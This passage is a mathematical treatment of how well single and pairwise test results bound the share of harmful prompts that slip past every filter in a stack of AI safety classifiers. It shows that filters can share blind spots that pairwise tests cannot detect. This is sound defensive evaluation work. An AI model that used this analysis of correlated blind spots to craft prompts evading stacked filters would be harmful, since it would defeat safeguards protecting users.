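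For example, if three filters each miss 60% of harmful prompts and each pair misses 30% in common, the Bonferroni upper bound on the share that all three miss is 100% − 180% + 90% = 10%. This is tighter than the 30% bound from the smallest overlap. If each filter misses 10% and each pair misses 1% in common, the smallest overlap gives the tighter bound, at 1% compared with 73% for Bonferroni.

Even when filters catch only half of the bad cases, their miss rates can be too low for the Bonferroni bound to be the tightest ceiling. For the three citation lookups in HALLMARK, the Bonferroni bound limits the share of fabrications that all three miss to 41.6%. The published rates also imply that the three pairwise miss overlaps average 30.4%. The share that all three miss can't exceed the smallest overlap, which can't exceed the average, so that share is at most 30.4%.

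### Why strong correlation narrows the range

The table shows the sharp limits for three filters that each miss 10% of harmful prompts, as the overlap of every pair increases:

| Miss overlap of each pair | Correlation | Floor | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0 | 0% | 1% |
| 3% | 0.22 | 0% | 3% |
| 5% | 0.44 | 0% | 5% |
| 7% | 0.67 | 4% | 7% |
| 9% | 0.89 | 8% | 9% |

The range widens until the overlap is half the miss rate and then narrows again. With an overlap of 9%, filter 2 misses 90% of the prompts that filter 1 misses, and so does filter 3. Each catches the other 10%, so together they catch at most 20%. Therefore, at least 80% of filter 1's misses, or 8% of all prompts, get past all three filters.

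Pairwise data can thus prove that a stack is bad. In the last row, the first two filters let through 9%, and adding the third can't bring this below 8%. The data can't prove this for the first row, where the joint miss rate could be anything from 0 to 1%.

With more filters, their misses must be more correlated before the lower bound on the share of harmful prompts that slip past all of them rises above zero. If all the filters have the same miss rate and all the pairs have the same overlap, the overlap must exceed half the miss rate with three filters and three quarters of it with five. If five filters each miss 10% of harmful prompts, the lower bound stays at zero until the share missed by both filters in every pair exceeds 7.5%.

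### More filters: the linear program

The eight-cell method extends to any number of filters, but with more than three it leaves more than one unknown. With five filters, the unknowns are the shares of the 32 verdict patterns. The single and pairwise rates, together with the requirement that the shares sum to 1, give only 16 equations. For example, the shares of the 16 patterns in which a given filter misses must add up to that filter's miss rate. No share can be negative. The sharp ceiling is the largest value the "all five miss" share can take under these conditions, and the sharp floor is the smallest. Standard software can find both by linear programming, which maximizes or minimizes a linear expression subject to linear equations and inequalities.

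George Boole posed the general problem in the nineteenth century, and Theodore Hailperin wrote it as a linear program in 1965. Boros and Lee (2021), in *Boole's probability bounding problem, linear programming aggregations, and nonnegative quadratic pseudo-Boolean functions*, point out that the resulting limits are sharp and that every value between them is possible. Mixing the two extreme distributions in different proportions can produce any joint miss rate between the limits without changing the single or pairwise rates.

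Each added filter doubles the number of unknowns. Ten filters give 1,024, which is still a small problem, but thirty give more than a billion. Boros and Lee describe signs that no fast method exists for the general case. Ramachandra and Natarajan (2020) note in *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* that even deciding whether a given set of single and pairwise rates can occur is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every large instance. Few deployers run enough filters for this difficulty to matter.

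For larger problems, Yang, Alajaji and Takahara propose a smaller program in *Linear Programming Bounds on the Union Probability*, whose size grows with the cube of the number of events. They prove that this program gives the sharp limits for up to five events. In randomly generated tests with eight and ten events, its limits were within 0.6 percentage points of the sharp ones.

### How the dual proves a bound

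Every linear program has a companion problem, called its dual. Here, the dual problem is to choose a rule for scoring prompts. A prompt's score is the sum of a fixed amount, an amount for each filter that misses it, and an amount for each pair of filters that both miss it. Any of these amounts may be negative. The evaluator can calculate the average score from the single and pairwise miss rates alone.

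Suppose the score is at least 1 for a prompt that every filter misses and at least 0 for every other prompt. The average score is then at least the joint miss rate, so it is a valid ceiling on that rate. Solving the dual gives the score with the lowest average. By a standard theorem of linear programming, that average equals the sharp ceiling.

In the smallest-overlap bound, a prompt's score is 1 if both filters in the chosen pair miss it and 0 otherwise. The Bonferroni bound also corresponds to a valid score, which is the amount each prompt contributes to the truncated sum. This score is a poor choice for good filters because it is highest for the prompts that all of them catch.

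With four or more filters, the best score can beat both of these, even if every filter is good. Suppose filters A, B, C and D each miss 100 of 1,000 harmful prompts. D has 60 misses in common with each of the other three, while A, B and C have 30 in common in each pair. The smallest overlap gives a ceiling of 3%. Now consider this score:

- 1 point if D misses the prompt
- minus 1 point for each of A, B and C that misses it together with D
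- plus 1 point for each pair among A, B and C that both miss it

A prompt that all four filters miss scores 1 − 3 + 3 = 1. If D misses a prompt, the score is 1, 0 or 0 when none, one or two of the other filters also miss it. If D catches the prompt, nothing is subtracted, so the score can't be negative. The average score is 10% − 18% + 9% = 1%, so at most 1% of harmful prompts slip past all four filters, which is a third of the smallest overlap.

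This works because A, B and C are weak on exactly the prompts that D misses. Each of them misses 60 of those 100 prompts, and any two of them miss at most 30 of the same prompts. The weak stack described above had the same rates and a ceiling of 10%, so at most 10% of D's misses, or 1% of all prompts, can get past all four filters. This ceiling cannot be lowered, because a stack with these overlaps can let through 10 prompts in 1,000.

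A score can also give a floor if it is at most 1 for a prompt that every filter misses and at most 0 for any other prompt. The three-filter floor m12 + m13 − m1 comes from adding a point if filters 1 and 2 both miss the prompt, adding a point if filters 1 and 3 both miss it, and subtracting a point if filter 1 misses it.

Nobody has to trust the software that found the bound. A vendor can publish the score, and a reader can check it against all 32 patterns for five filters and then calculate the average. An invalid bound, like the one Bensalem and colleagues proposed for their care robot, would fail the check.

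No short list of scores covers every stack. Boros and Lee study the functions of this form that are never negative, and explain that the number needed to generate all the others grows exponentially with the number of events. Three filters need only the four expressions in the ceiling above, but each additional filter requires new kinds of expression.

### Named formulas for the ceiling

Several formulas improve on the Bonferroni bound without a linear program. They bound the probability that at least one event occurs. In a filter stack, each event is a filter catching the prompt, so the joint miss rate is one minus this probability. A lower bound on the probability therefore gives an upper bound on the joint miss rate, and vice versa.

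**Dawson–Sankoff (1967) gives a ceiling.** It needs only S1 and S2, the sums of the catch rates and of the pairwise catch overlaps. For any whole number s of at least 2,

joint miss rate ≤ 1 − 2 S1 / s + 2 S2 / (s(s − 1))

Setting s to 2 gives the Bonferroni bound. The best choice of s is 2 plus the whole-number part of 2 S2 / S1. *A lower bound on the probability of a finite union of events* (Kuai, Alajaji and Takahara, 2000) uses this form. In the running example, 2 × 8.1 / 4.5 is 3.6, so s is 5 and the ceiling is 1 − 1.8 + 0.81 = 1%.

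The scores show why changing s makes such a difference:

| Filters that catch the prompt | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score with s = 2 (Bonferroni) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Score with s = 5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The score is zero when exactly s − 1 or s filters catch a prompt, so the formula is most accurate when s matches the number of filters that usually catch a prompt. With good filters, that is all or nearly all of them. The Bonferroni bound always sets s to 2.

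Yang and colleagues show in their survey that S1 and S2 alone allow no tighter upper bound, so the formula is useful when a report gives only averages.

**De Caen (1997) also gives a ceiling.** It uses each filter's catch rate ci and the total Ti, which is ci plus filter i's catch overlaps with all the other filters:

joint miss rate ≤ 1 − (sum over the filters of ci² / Ti)

This bound comes from splitting the credit for each caught prompt equally among the filters that catch it. If K filters catch a prompt, each gets 1/K, so the credits add up to the share of prompts that at least one filter catches. Ti / ci is the average of K over the prompts that filter i catches. The average of 1/K over those prompts is at least one divided by the average of K, which is ci / Ti.

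In the running example, Ti is 0.9 + 4 × 0.81 = 4.14, so K averages 4.14 / 0.9 = 4.6 over the prompts each filter catches. Each filter's credit is therefore at least 0.9 / 4.6, or 19.57%. Together the five filters catch at least 97.83% of harmful prompts, so at most 2.17% slip past all of them.

**Kuai–Alajaji–Takahara (2000) gives a ceiling that is at least as good as both.** It uses the same totals as de Caen's formula but adds the fact that K is a whole number. Writing ri for Ti / ci and ki for the whole-number part of ri, the formula is

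joint miss rate ≤ 1 − (sum over the filters of ci × [1/ki − (ri − ki) / (ki(ki + 1))])

K, the number of filters that catch a prompt, is a whole number, so 4.6 can only be an average. Among the prompts that a given filter catches, the average of 1/K is lowest if exactly four filters catch 40% of them and all five catch the other 60%. That average is 0.22, compared with 0.217 in de Caen's formula. Each filter's credit therefore rises to 19.8%, the five together catch at least 99% of harmful prompts, and the ceiling on the share that slips past all of them falls to 1%.

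Yang and colleagues give a short proof that this method never raises de Caen's guaranteed catch share by more than a factor of 9/8. Even a small increase matters for a good stack, because it can greatly lower the ceiling on the joint miss rate. In the example, the guarantee rises from 97.83% to 99%, which lowers that ceiling from 2.17% to 1%.

For good filters, though, both the newer formula and Dawson–Sankoff reduce to the average miss overlap. With five filters, this happens if, on average, at least three of the other four catch whatever any one filter catches. The simplest bound is the smallest overlap, which can't be higher than the average. If one of the ten pairs had an overlap of 0.2% and the other nine had 1%, the two formulas would give 0.92%, and the simplest bound would give 0.2%. An evaluator who has every overlap should therefore look for the smallest before trying the more complicated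 formulas.

### The spanning-tree floor

The Hunter–Worsley bound works in the opposite direction and gives a floor on the joint miss rate. To use it, draw each filter as a point and connect the points with lines so that every filter is linked to every other, directly or indirectly, without any loops. This is a spanning tree, and with n filters it always has n − 1 lines. Then

joint miss rate ≥ 1 − S1 + (sum of the catch overlaps along the lines)

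Li proves the bound by adding the filters one at a time, starting from any point on the tree and following the lines. Each new filter adds at most the prompts that it catches but the filter it attaches to misses. The share of such prompts is the new filter's catch rate minus its overlap with that filter. The best tree has the largest total overlap. Kruskal's algorithm finds it quickly by repeatedly adding the largest remaining overlap that doesn't close a loop.

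With three filters, the possible trees give the three non-zero expressions in the floor formula. The 81% safety guarantee for the care robot was also a tree bound, because it added back two of the three overlaps. According to *On the probability of Boolean functions of events* (2020), the Hunter–Worsley bound is the value of one valid solution of the dual, so it is a correct floor but not always the best one.

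Ramachandra and Natarajan give an example with four events that have probabilities of 35%, 19%, 13% and 20% and overlaps between 0.1% and 3%. If these were the catch rates of four very weak filters, the individual rates alone would give a floor of 13% on the joint miss rate. The best tree raises that floor to 20%, and the linear program raises it to 21.6%. The Bonferroni ceiling is 23.7%, and it is sharp because three filters this weak need not catch any prompt in common.

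The formulas can also fall well short of the linear program. One test case in Yang and colleagues has six events, and at least one of them occurs 78.9% of the time. Read as catches, that is a joint miss rate of 21.1%:

| Method | Floor | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hunter–Worsley | 0% | |
| Dawson–Sankoff | | 29.9% |
| De Caen | | 29.1% |
| Kuai–Alajaji–Takahara | | 27.5% |
| Linear program | 14.5% | 21.1% |

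The tree bound gives a lower bound of −14.4%, which counts as zero, while the linear program gives a lower bound of 14.5% of prompts getting through, using the same overlaps. Its upper bound happens to equal the true rate. With only six filters, there is little reason to use the weaker bounds unless the evaluator has only totals, not the individual overlaps.

### The running example

For the five filters that each miss 10% with overlaps of 1%, the methods compare as follows:

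| Ceiling | Information used | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bonferroni, 1 − S1 + S2 | totals of catch rates and overlaps | 460% |
| Fréchet | single rates | 10% |
| De Caen | single rates and each filter's total overlap | 2.17% |
| Dawson–Sankoff | totals of catch rates and overlaps | 1% |
| Kuai–Alajaji–Takahara | single rates and each filter's total overlap | 1% |
| Smallest miss overlap | one pair | 1% |

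Bonferroni and Dawson–Sankoff use the same two totals, so the 460% comes from how the Bonferroni formula combines them, not from a lack of data.

Neither method for the floor helps here. The Fréchet floor is −350% and the best tree gives −26%, so both count as zero.

The linear program can't improve on a range of 0 to 1%. Ramachandra and Natarajan prove sharp bounds for events that are pairwise independent, as the misses of these five filters are. Their results imply that, for filters with equal miss rates, the smallest overlap is the sharp upper bound when each filter misses at most 1/(n − 1) of the prompts, which is 25% for five filters. With five filters, the sharp lower bound is zero unless each filter misses more than 75%.

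For weaker filters, the smallest pairwise overlap is no longer the tightest upper bound on the share of harmful prompts that every filter misses. If eleven pairwise independent filters each miss half of these prompts, any two filters both miss 25%, but the tightest upper bound on the share that all eleven miss is 8.3%. With five such filters it is 16.7%, which the Dawson–Sankoff bound also gives.

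Out of a million harmful prompts, the five filters in the running example could therefore let through as few as 0 or as many as 10,000, and some stacks reach each limit. If the filters' misses were mutually independent, the expected number would be 10.

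## Filters that look independent in pairs can still fail together

The five filters in the running example each miss 10% of harmful prompts, and any two of them both miss 1%. They are pairwise independent because 1% is the product of the two miss rates. Multiplying all five rates to get a joint miss rate of 0.001% requires mutual independence, which pairwise independence does not guarantee.

Ramachandra and Natarajan note that William Feller credits Sergei Bernstein with one of the earliest examples of the difference between pairwise and full independence. The standard version uses two fair coins. Suppose someone tosses both for each prompt. Filter 1 misses the prompt if the first coin lands heads, filter 2 misses it if the second lands heads, and filter 3 misses it if the coins match. Each filter misses half the prompts, and both filters in any pair miss a quarter, as they would if the filters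 were independent. But all three miss when both coins land heads, which happens 25% of the time rather than the 12.5% expected under full independence. If filter 3 instead misses when the coins differ, the single and pairwise rates stay the same, but no prompt gets past all three.

### Two stacks with the same test report

The same thing can happen with five good filters. The table shows how a million harmful prompts could divide in three different stacks:

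| Filters that miss the prompt | Blind-spot stack | Pairs-only stack | Mutually independent stack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 540,000 | 600,000 | 590,490 |
| Exactly one | 450,000 | 300,000 | 328,050 |
| Exactly two | 0 | 100,000 | 72,900 |
| Exactly three | 0 | 0 | 8,100 |
| Exactly four | 0 | 0 | 450 |
| All five | 10,000 | 0 | 10 |

Each row is split evenly among the filters or groups of filters. In the blind-spot stack, each filter misses 90,000 prompts (9%) that the other four catch, and all five miss another 10,000 (1%). Each filter therefore misses 100,000 in total, and any two share those same 10,000 misses.

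In the pairs-only stack, each filter misses 60,000 prompts (6%) that all the others catch, and both filters in each of the ten pairs miss another 10,000 (1%) that the other three catch. Each filter belongs to four pairs, so it misses 60,000 + 40,000 = 100,000 prompts in total. Any two filters again have 10,000 missed prompts in common.

All three stacks have the same single-filter and pairwise results, but the joint miss rate is 1% in the blind-spot stack, zero in the pairs-only stack and 0.001% in the mutually independent stack.

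The independence product assumes that a third filter misses 10% of the prompts that two others both miss. Pairwise tests don't measure this share, which is 100% in the blind-spot stack and 0% in the pairs-only stack.

Testing more prompts doesn't help if the tests still cover only pairs. Li, whose theorem on pairwise overlaps applies to any system with three or more components, gives two reasons an audit can fail to reveal the effect of dependence. One is sampling error, which shrinks as the audit grows. The other is a "structural gap", which comes from interactions among three or more components and remains even if the pairwise rates are known perfectly. For these five filters, testing a billion prompts would measure the 10% individual and 1% pairwise miss rates more precisely, but the joint miss rate could still be anything from 0 to 1%.

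Running any three of the filters on the same prompts would distinguish the stacks. Out of a million prompts, the number that get past all three filters would be 10,000 in the blind-spot stack, zero in the pairs-only stack and 1,000 under mutual independence.

### Adding more filters

The blind-spot construction also works for other numbers of filters. Suppose *n* filters each miss a share *p* of harmful prompts. A share *p*² slips past all of them, and each filter also misses a share *p* − *p*² that all the others catch. Any two filters then both miss a share *p*², as independence requires. The shares fit within 100% if there are at most 1 + 1/*p* filters, or eleven at a miss rate of 10%.

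Suppose each of eleven filters misses 10% of harmful prompts, with 1% of the prompts getting past all eleven and each of the others getting past exactly one. Every pair of filters is uncorrelated, but any two together already block everything that all eleven block, so the other nine add nothing. If all eleven filters were independent, only one prompt in 100 billion would get past them all.

With more filters the ceiling does fall, but slowly:

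joint miss rate ≤ *p* / (*p* + *n*(1 − *p*))

De Caen's formula gives this bound for equal, pairwise independent filters. The bound can also be proved by scoring each prompt, as in the proof of the linear-programming bounds. Let N be the number of filters that miss a prompt, and give the prompt a score of (N − *c*)² / (*n* − *c*)² for some fixed *c* below *n*. The score is never negative, and it is 1 if every filter misses, so its average is at least the joint miss rate. That average depends only on the mean and variance of N. Pairwise independence determines both, because the variance of a sum depends only on the individual terms and pairs of terms. Setting *c* to (*n* − 1)*p* gives the lowest average, which is the formula above.

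With 101 filters that each miss 10%, *c* is 10. The average of (N − 10)² is 9.1, and dividing by 91² gives a bound of 0.11%. *Exact expressions for the maximal probability that all k-wise independent bits are 1* (Berend, Ernst and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact maximum and a distribution that reaches it. For these 101 filters, that distribution has 0.11% of prompts getting past all of them and every other prompt getting past exactly ten. The score is zero for those other prompts, so the bound equals the maximum. The formula is exact whenever (*n* − 1)*p* is a whole number of at least 1, and slightly too high when (*n* − 1)*p* falls between those whole numbers.

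The table gives the exact maximum for filters that each miss 10%:

| Filters | Independence product | Highest possible joint miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 11 | 1 in 10¹¹ | 1 in 100 |
| 21 | 1 in 10²¹ | 1 in 190 |
| 51 | 1 in 10⁵¹ | 1 in 460 |
| 101 | 1 in 10¹⁰¹ | 1 in 910 |

If the filters are mutually independent, each added one divides the joint miss rate by ten. When the evaluator knows only that they are pairwise independent, the upper bound on that rate falls roughly as 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of filters, so halving it takes about twice as many. Five mutually independent filters would have a joint miss rate of 1 in 100,000, but guaranteeing that rate from pairwise independence alone takes about 11,100 filters.

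The filters don't need equal miss rates for this to happen. Ramachandra and Natarajan give an example of twelve pairwise independent events with probabilities from 6.5% to 96.6%. If these are the miss rates of twelve filters, up to 0.64% of harmful prompts can get past all of them. This maximum is the product of the two lowest miss rates, so the other ten filters again do nothing to lower it. Multiplying all twelve rates gives about 0.00027%, less than a two-thousandth of the maximum.

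### Testing larger groups

An evaluator could also test filters in groups of three or four. Events are *k*-wise independent if, for every group of up to *k* of them, the chance that all occur is the product of their individual chances. Computer scientists study this condition because some randomised algorithms work just as well with *k*-wise independent bits, which can be generated from fewer truly random bits. Their results on the chance that all the bits equal 1 also apply to the chance that all the filters miss a harmful prompt.

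Suppose that the five filters pass every such test, so that each measured overlap is what independence predicts:

| Largest groups tested | Miss overlap of each such group | Possible joint miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two filters | 1% | 0 to 1% |
| Three filters | 0.1% | 0 to 0.1% |
| Four filters | 0.01% | 0 to 0.01% |
| All five | 0.001% | 0.001% |

As with pairs, the joint miss rate cannot exceed the smallest measured overlap. Berend and colleagues prove that this limit is sharp exactly when the miss rate *p* is at most 1/(*n* − *k* + 1). With five filters, it is sharp for miss rates of up to 25% when pairs are tested, 33% for groups of three and 50% for groups of four.

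The lower limit on the share of harmful prompts that slip past all five filters stays at zero even after testing every group of four. *On K-wise Independent Distributions and Boolean Functions* (Benjamini, Gurel-Gurevich and Peled, 2012) proves this for any miss rate up to 50%, using a parity trick that extends the coin example. Each prompt has a set of filters that can miss it, drawn with equal probability from all sets of zero, two or four filters. Each filter in the set then misses the prompt with a probability of 20%, independently of the others. A filter is in the set half the time, so its miss rate is 10%. Any four filters behave independently, because whether each one is in the set is like a separate coin toss, and those four results determine whether the fifth is in the set. But the set never contains all five filters, so no prompt gets past them all.

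Out of a million prompts, 100 would get past any given group of four filters. If all five filters are mutually independent, the fifth catches 90 of those. In the parity stack it catches all 100, and in a stack at the upper limit it catches none. Testing four filters at a time can't distinguish these three cases.

For large stacks, Benjamini and colleagues prove a general ceiling for even *k*:

joint miss rate ≤ *pⁿ* / (chance that at most *k*/2 of *n* mutually independent filters catch a prompt)

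For *k* = 2, this is the formula with the 1/*n* decline. For 101 filters that each miss 10%, the general formula gives 1 in 910 with pairs and about 1 in 410,000 with groups of four. The second figure requires knowing the overlaps of more than four million groups of four, and it is still far above the independence product of 1 in 10¹⁰¹.

*The Maximal Probability that k-wise Independent Bits are All 1* (Peled, Yadin and Yehudayoff, 2008) shows that this ceiling is usually about the same size as the true maximum. If *k* and *p* stay fixed while the number of filters, *n*, grows, the highest possible joint miss rate falls like 1/*n* for groups of two or three, 1/*n*² for four or five, and so on. Moving from pairs to groups of three lowers the ceiling to 1 in 9,100 for the 101 filters, but doesn't make it fall faster as more filters are added.

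They also cite a result that the joint miss rate is at most twice the independence product if the average number of filters that catch a prompt is no more than *k*/2. Since *k* can't exceed the number of filters, this applies only when the filters catch, on average, half the prompts or fewer.

### A small error in catches is a large error in misses

Other results on incomplete overlaps seem more encouraging. In *Approximate Inclusion-Exclusion*, Linial and Nisan (1990) study how well the overlaps of up to *k* events determine the chance that at least one of *n* events occurs, allowing any kind of dependence. When *k* is below about the square root of *n*, an estimate can be wrong by a factor of order *n*/*k*². Above that, the relative error shrinks exponentially as *k* grows.

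Suppose two stacks of 100 filters have identical overlaps for all groups of up to *k* filters. "Approximate Inclusion-Exclusion" (Linial and Nisan, 1990) gives an explicit bound on how much the shares of prompts that at least one filter catches can differ between the stacks. They can differ by a factor of at most 25.5 if *k* is 2, 1.7 if *k* is 10 and 1.08 if *k* is 20. This is good accuracy from a small part of the full formula, but 100 filters form about 17 trillion groups of ten.

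For good filters, however, the share of harmful prompts that at least one filter catches is easy to approximate. It is between 99% and 100% in the running example, so guessing 100% is off by about 1% at most. In the blind-spot stack, the same guess implies a joint miss rate of zero, but the true rate is 1%.

Linial and Nisan also solve the case in which only the overlap of all *n* events is unknown. For five events, the possible values for the probability that at least one occurs differ by a factor of at most 16/15. The parity trick reaches this limit with five filters that each catch half the prompts, where any four filters are independent. Depending on which parity the stack uses, the filters together catch either 100% or 93.75% of prompts. These catch rates are close, but the share of prompts that all five filters miss is zero in the first case and 6.25% in the second.

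Barvinok (2025), in *Computing the Probability of Intersection*, warns that subtracting such an estimate from 1 can produce "a huge relative error" when the chance that no event occurs is very small. Barvinok also proves that much less information is enough when each event is rare, depends on only a few of many independent inputs, and shares inputs with few other events. In that case, the overlaps of groups of events whose size grows only with the logarithm of *n* determine the chance that no event occurs to within a small relative error.

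A filter stack does not meet the theorem's conditions. The events here are catches, and even in the most favourable case the theorem requires each to have a probability below 1 in 3,375, but good filters catch most harmful prompts. The filters also all read the same prompt instead of separate inputs.

### Are these stacks too contrived to matter?

Real filters are unlikely to match the exact numbers in these stacks. In the blind-spot stack, the filters fail together on 1% of prompts, and their failures never overlap on the rest. Every pair has a correlation of zero because the positive dependence on the blind spot exactly cancels the negative dependence elsewhere.

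Some development practices could make this pattern more likely, though. If a team trains each new filter on prompts that the existing ones miss, the filters may end up missing different familiar attacks. They could still all miss an attack that nobody on the team has thought of. These two effects would partly cancel in the pairwise correlations, which could come out close to zero.

An evaluator who wants to rule out such stacks needs an assumption about groups of three or more filters. Association, the condition in Li's duality theorem, is sufficient, because if the misses are associated and every pair has zero correlation, the filters must be mutually independent.

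To see why, take two separate groups of filters, G and H. The number of misses in G, minus 1 if all of G miss, never decreases when another filter misses. The same is true for H. Association rules out a negative covariance between two such quantities, which implies

0 ≤ cov(all of G miss, all of H miss) ≤ cov(number of misses in G, number of misses in H)

The last covariance is the sum of the covariances of all pairs with one filter in G and one in H, which is zero. The chance that both groups miss entirely is therefore the product of their separate chances. Applying this to one filter at a time shows that the miss rates multiply for every group. (Assuming that all filters have the same chance of missing a given prompt, and err independently once the prompt is fixed, is stronger and has the same effect.)

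The blind-spot stack violates association. At least one of filters 1 and 2 fails on 19% of the prompts, and at least one of filters 3 and 4 also fails on 19%. Under association, both pairs would have a failure on at least 3.6% of the prompts, but this happens on only 1%. This check requires results for all four filters on the same prompts, so an evaluator with only pairwise data has to justify assuming association in some other way.

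Even if the filters' misses are associated, independence follows only when their correlations are exactly zero, and a test can show only that they are small. Suppose that all five filters miss the same 0.1% of prompts and err independently on the rest, with each filter still missing 10% overall. These misses are associated. Each pair of filters shares misses on 1.08% of prompts, compared with 1% under independence, so in a test of 1,000 prompts a typical pair would have about eleven shared misses instead of ten. The test could not reliably distinguish that difference from chance, yet about 0.1% of prompts would get past all five filters, a hundred times the share expected under independence.

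## Shared difficulty and common causes

An evaluator can rule out a shared blind spot without testing larger groups of filters only by assuming something about why filters fail together. Reliability engineers have long used two such assumptions. One is that some inputs are harder than others for every component. The other is that a single cause sometimes disables all the components at once.

### The difficulty model

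In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed that programs written independently for the same task do not necessarily fail independently, although engineers had hoped they would. Eckhardt and Lee studied systems that run several such programs, each written by a separate team, and take a majority vote.

Their model gives every input a number θ, the share of all the programs that teams might write that fail on it. For a filter stack, θ is the difficulty of a prompt, meaning the chance that a filter misses it. The model assumes that the filters are alike, so that a given prompt is equally difficult for all of them. It also assumes that the filters err independently once the prompt is fixed. All *n* filters then miss a prompt of difficulty θ with probability θⁿ. Averaging over the population of harmful prompts, which E[ ] denotes, gives

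joint miss rate = E[θⁿ]

When the filters are alike, each has miss rate *p* = E[θ], and each pair has miss overlap *q* = E[θ²]. The difference *q* − *p*² is both the variance of θ and the covariance of two filters' misses, so the misses are positively correlated unless every prompt is equally difficult.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins. Under one condition each lands tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%. If both conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%. Neither coin affects the other, but the same condition changes the chance of tails for both.

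In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain the result by noting that if one program fails on an unknown input, the input is probably difficult, so the next program is more likely to fail too. For filters, B's miss rate on the prompts that A misses is *p* + Var(θ)/*p*.

For larger groups, E[θⁿ] is at least *p*ⁿ, the independence product, because θⁿ curves upwards. A prompt that is harder than average therefore raises the mean more than a prompt that is easier by the same amount lowers it.

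### Five filters and a few hard prompts

Suppose that 5% of harmful prompts are hard, and each filter misses 80% of those. The other 95% are easy, and each filter misses 5% of them. Each filter then misses 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 8.75% of harmful prompts. If misses are independent within each group, any two filters both miss 0.05 × 0.8² + 0.95 × 0.05² ≈ 3.44% of harmful prompts.

The table follows the prompts through a stack of such filters:

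| Filters that have missed | Share of all prompts left | Hard prompts among those left | Miss rate of the next filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 5% | 8.75% |
| 1 | 8.75% | 45.7% | 39.3% |
| 2 | 3.44% | 93.1% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 2.57% | 99.5% | 79.7% |
| 4 | 2.05% | 99.97% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 1.64% | | |

The joint miss rate of five filters is 1.64%, about 3,200 times the independence product of 0.0005%. The first two filters remove nearly all the easy prompts. After that, almost all the remaining prompts are hard, and each new filter catches only a fifth of what is left. It would take 42 of these filters to bring the joint miss rate down to 0.0005%.

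Improving the filters on easy prompts barely reduces the share of harmful prompts that gets past all of them either. If developers halve the miss rate on easy prompts from 5% to 2.5%, each filter's overall miss rate falls from 8.75% to about 6.4%, but five filters together still miss 1.64% of harmful prompts. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a related trade-off, in which debugging makes each program more reliable but may also make the programs less diverse. A team that patches all its filters against the same published list of attacks could face the same trade-off.

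### What zero correlation proves under the model

In the running example, each pair's 1% overlap equals *p*², so θ has zero variance and every prompt has a difficulty of 10%, except for a set of prompts with zero probability. The joint miss rate is therefore exactly 0.001%. Eckhardt and Lee prove that, in general, alike filters are mutually independent if and only if difficulty is constant, and that testing pairs is enough to establish independence.

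The model rules out the blind-spot stack, in which 1% of harmful prompts slip past every filter. Such a stack needs negative dependence, meaning that a miss by one filter makes a miss by another less likely, and filters that are alike can't have this.

Eckhardt and Lee think constant difficulty is unlikely in most applications. They also warn against treating rare failures as evidence of independence, which depends on how much θ varies rather than how low it is. In one of their examples, 98.98% of inputs cause no program to fail, and each of the rest causes at most a tenth of programs to fail. A single program fails on average twice in 10,000 inputs. Getting the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion takes five programs under the independence formula, but seventeen under the difficulty model.

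### The range for a given miss rate and overlap

An evaluator who accepts the model usually knows *p* and *q* but not how difficulty is distributed. These two numbers still give sharp bounds on the joint miss rate.

For the floor, consider only the prompts that filter 1 misses. Hard prompts are overrepresented among them, and their average difficulty is *q*/*p*. The other *n* − 1 filters all miss such a prompt with probability θⁿ⁻¹, whose average is at least (*q*/*p*)ⁿ⁻¹ because the function curves upwards. Multiplying by the share of prompts that filter 1 misses gives

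joint miss rate ≥ *p* (*q*/*p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = *q*ⁿ⁻¹ / *p*ⁿ⁻²

For the ceiling, consider the prompts that a given filter catches. Their average difficulty is *a* = (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *p*). If the filters run one after another, the chance that *k* filters miss a prompt and the next one catches it is θᵏ(1 − θ). By the same argument as before, the average of this is at least (1 − *p*)*a*ᵏ. Adding up these shares for *k* from 0 to *n* − 1 gives the least that the whole stack can catch, so

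joint miss rate ≤ 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 + *a* + *a*² + … + *a*ⁿ⁻¹)

For five filters with the rates in the easy-and-hard example, the model puts the share of harmful prompts that slip past all five between 0.21% and 3.11%. Without the model, the range is 0 to 3.44%. The model barely lowers the upper bound, but it raises the lower bound to about 400 times the product of the miss rates, so multiplying the rates as if the filters were independent gives far too low a figure.

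A stack reaches the floor if each filter has a 39.3% chance of missing each prompt in a group that makes up 22.3% of the total, and every filter catches the rest. It reaches the ceiling if every filter misses the same 3.1% of prompts and each misses 5.8% of the rest. Evaluators can't tell these stacks apart using only single and pairwise miss rates, but adding filters affects them very differently. With ten filters, the share of prompts that slip past all of them falls to 0.002% in the first stack but stays at 3.11% in the second.

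The table shows the range for five filters that each miss 10%:

| Miss overlap of each pair | Range without the model | Range with the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0 to 1% | 0.001% exactly |
| 1.1% | 0 to 1.1% | 0.0015% to 0.12% |
| 2% | 0 to 2% | 0.016% to 1.2% |
| 3% | 0 to 3% | 0.08% to 2.4% |
| 5% | 0 to 5% | 0.6% to 4.7% |

Even under the model, raising the overlap from 1% to 1.1% raises the ceiling more than a hundredfold.

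Measuring one group of three filters helps much more under the model than without it. In the easy-and-hard example, 2.57% of prompts get past all three filters. Combined with *p* and *q*, this figure narrows the range for the share that gets past all five filters from 0.21–3.11% to 1.64–2.41%.

### Checking whether filters are alike

Under the model, the filters are alike, so they have equal miss rates, equal overlaps and no negative correlations. If pairwise data clearly contradict any of these, that is a reason to abandon the formulas. If three filters were run on the same test, their joint miss rate must also lie between the floor and the ceiling for *n* = 3.

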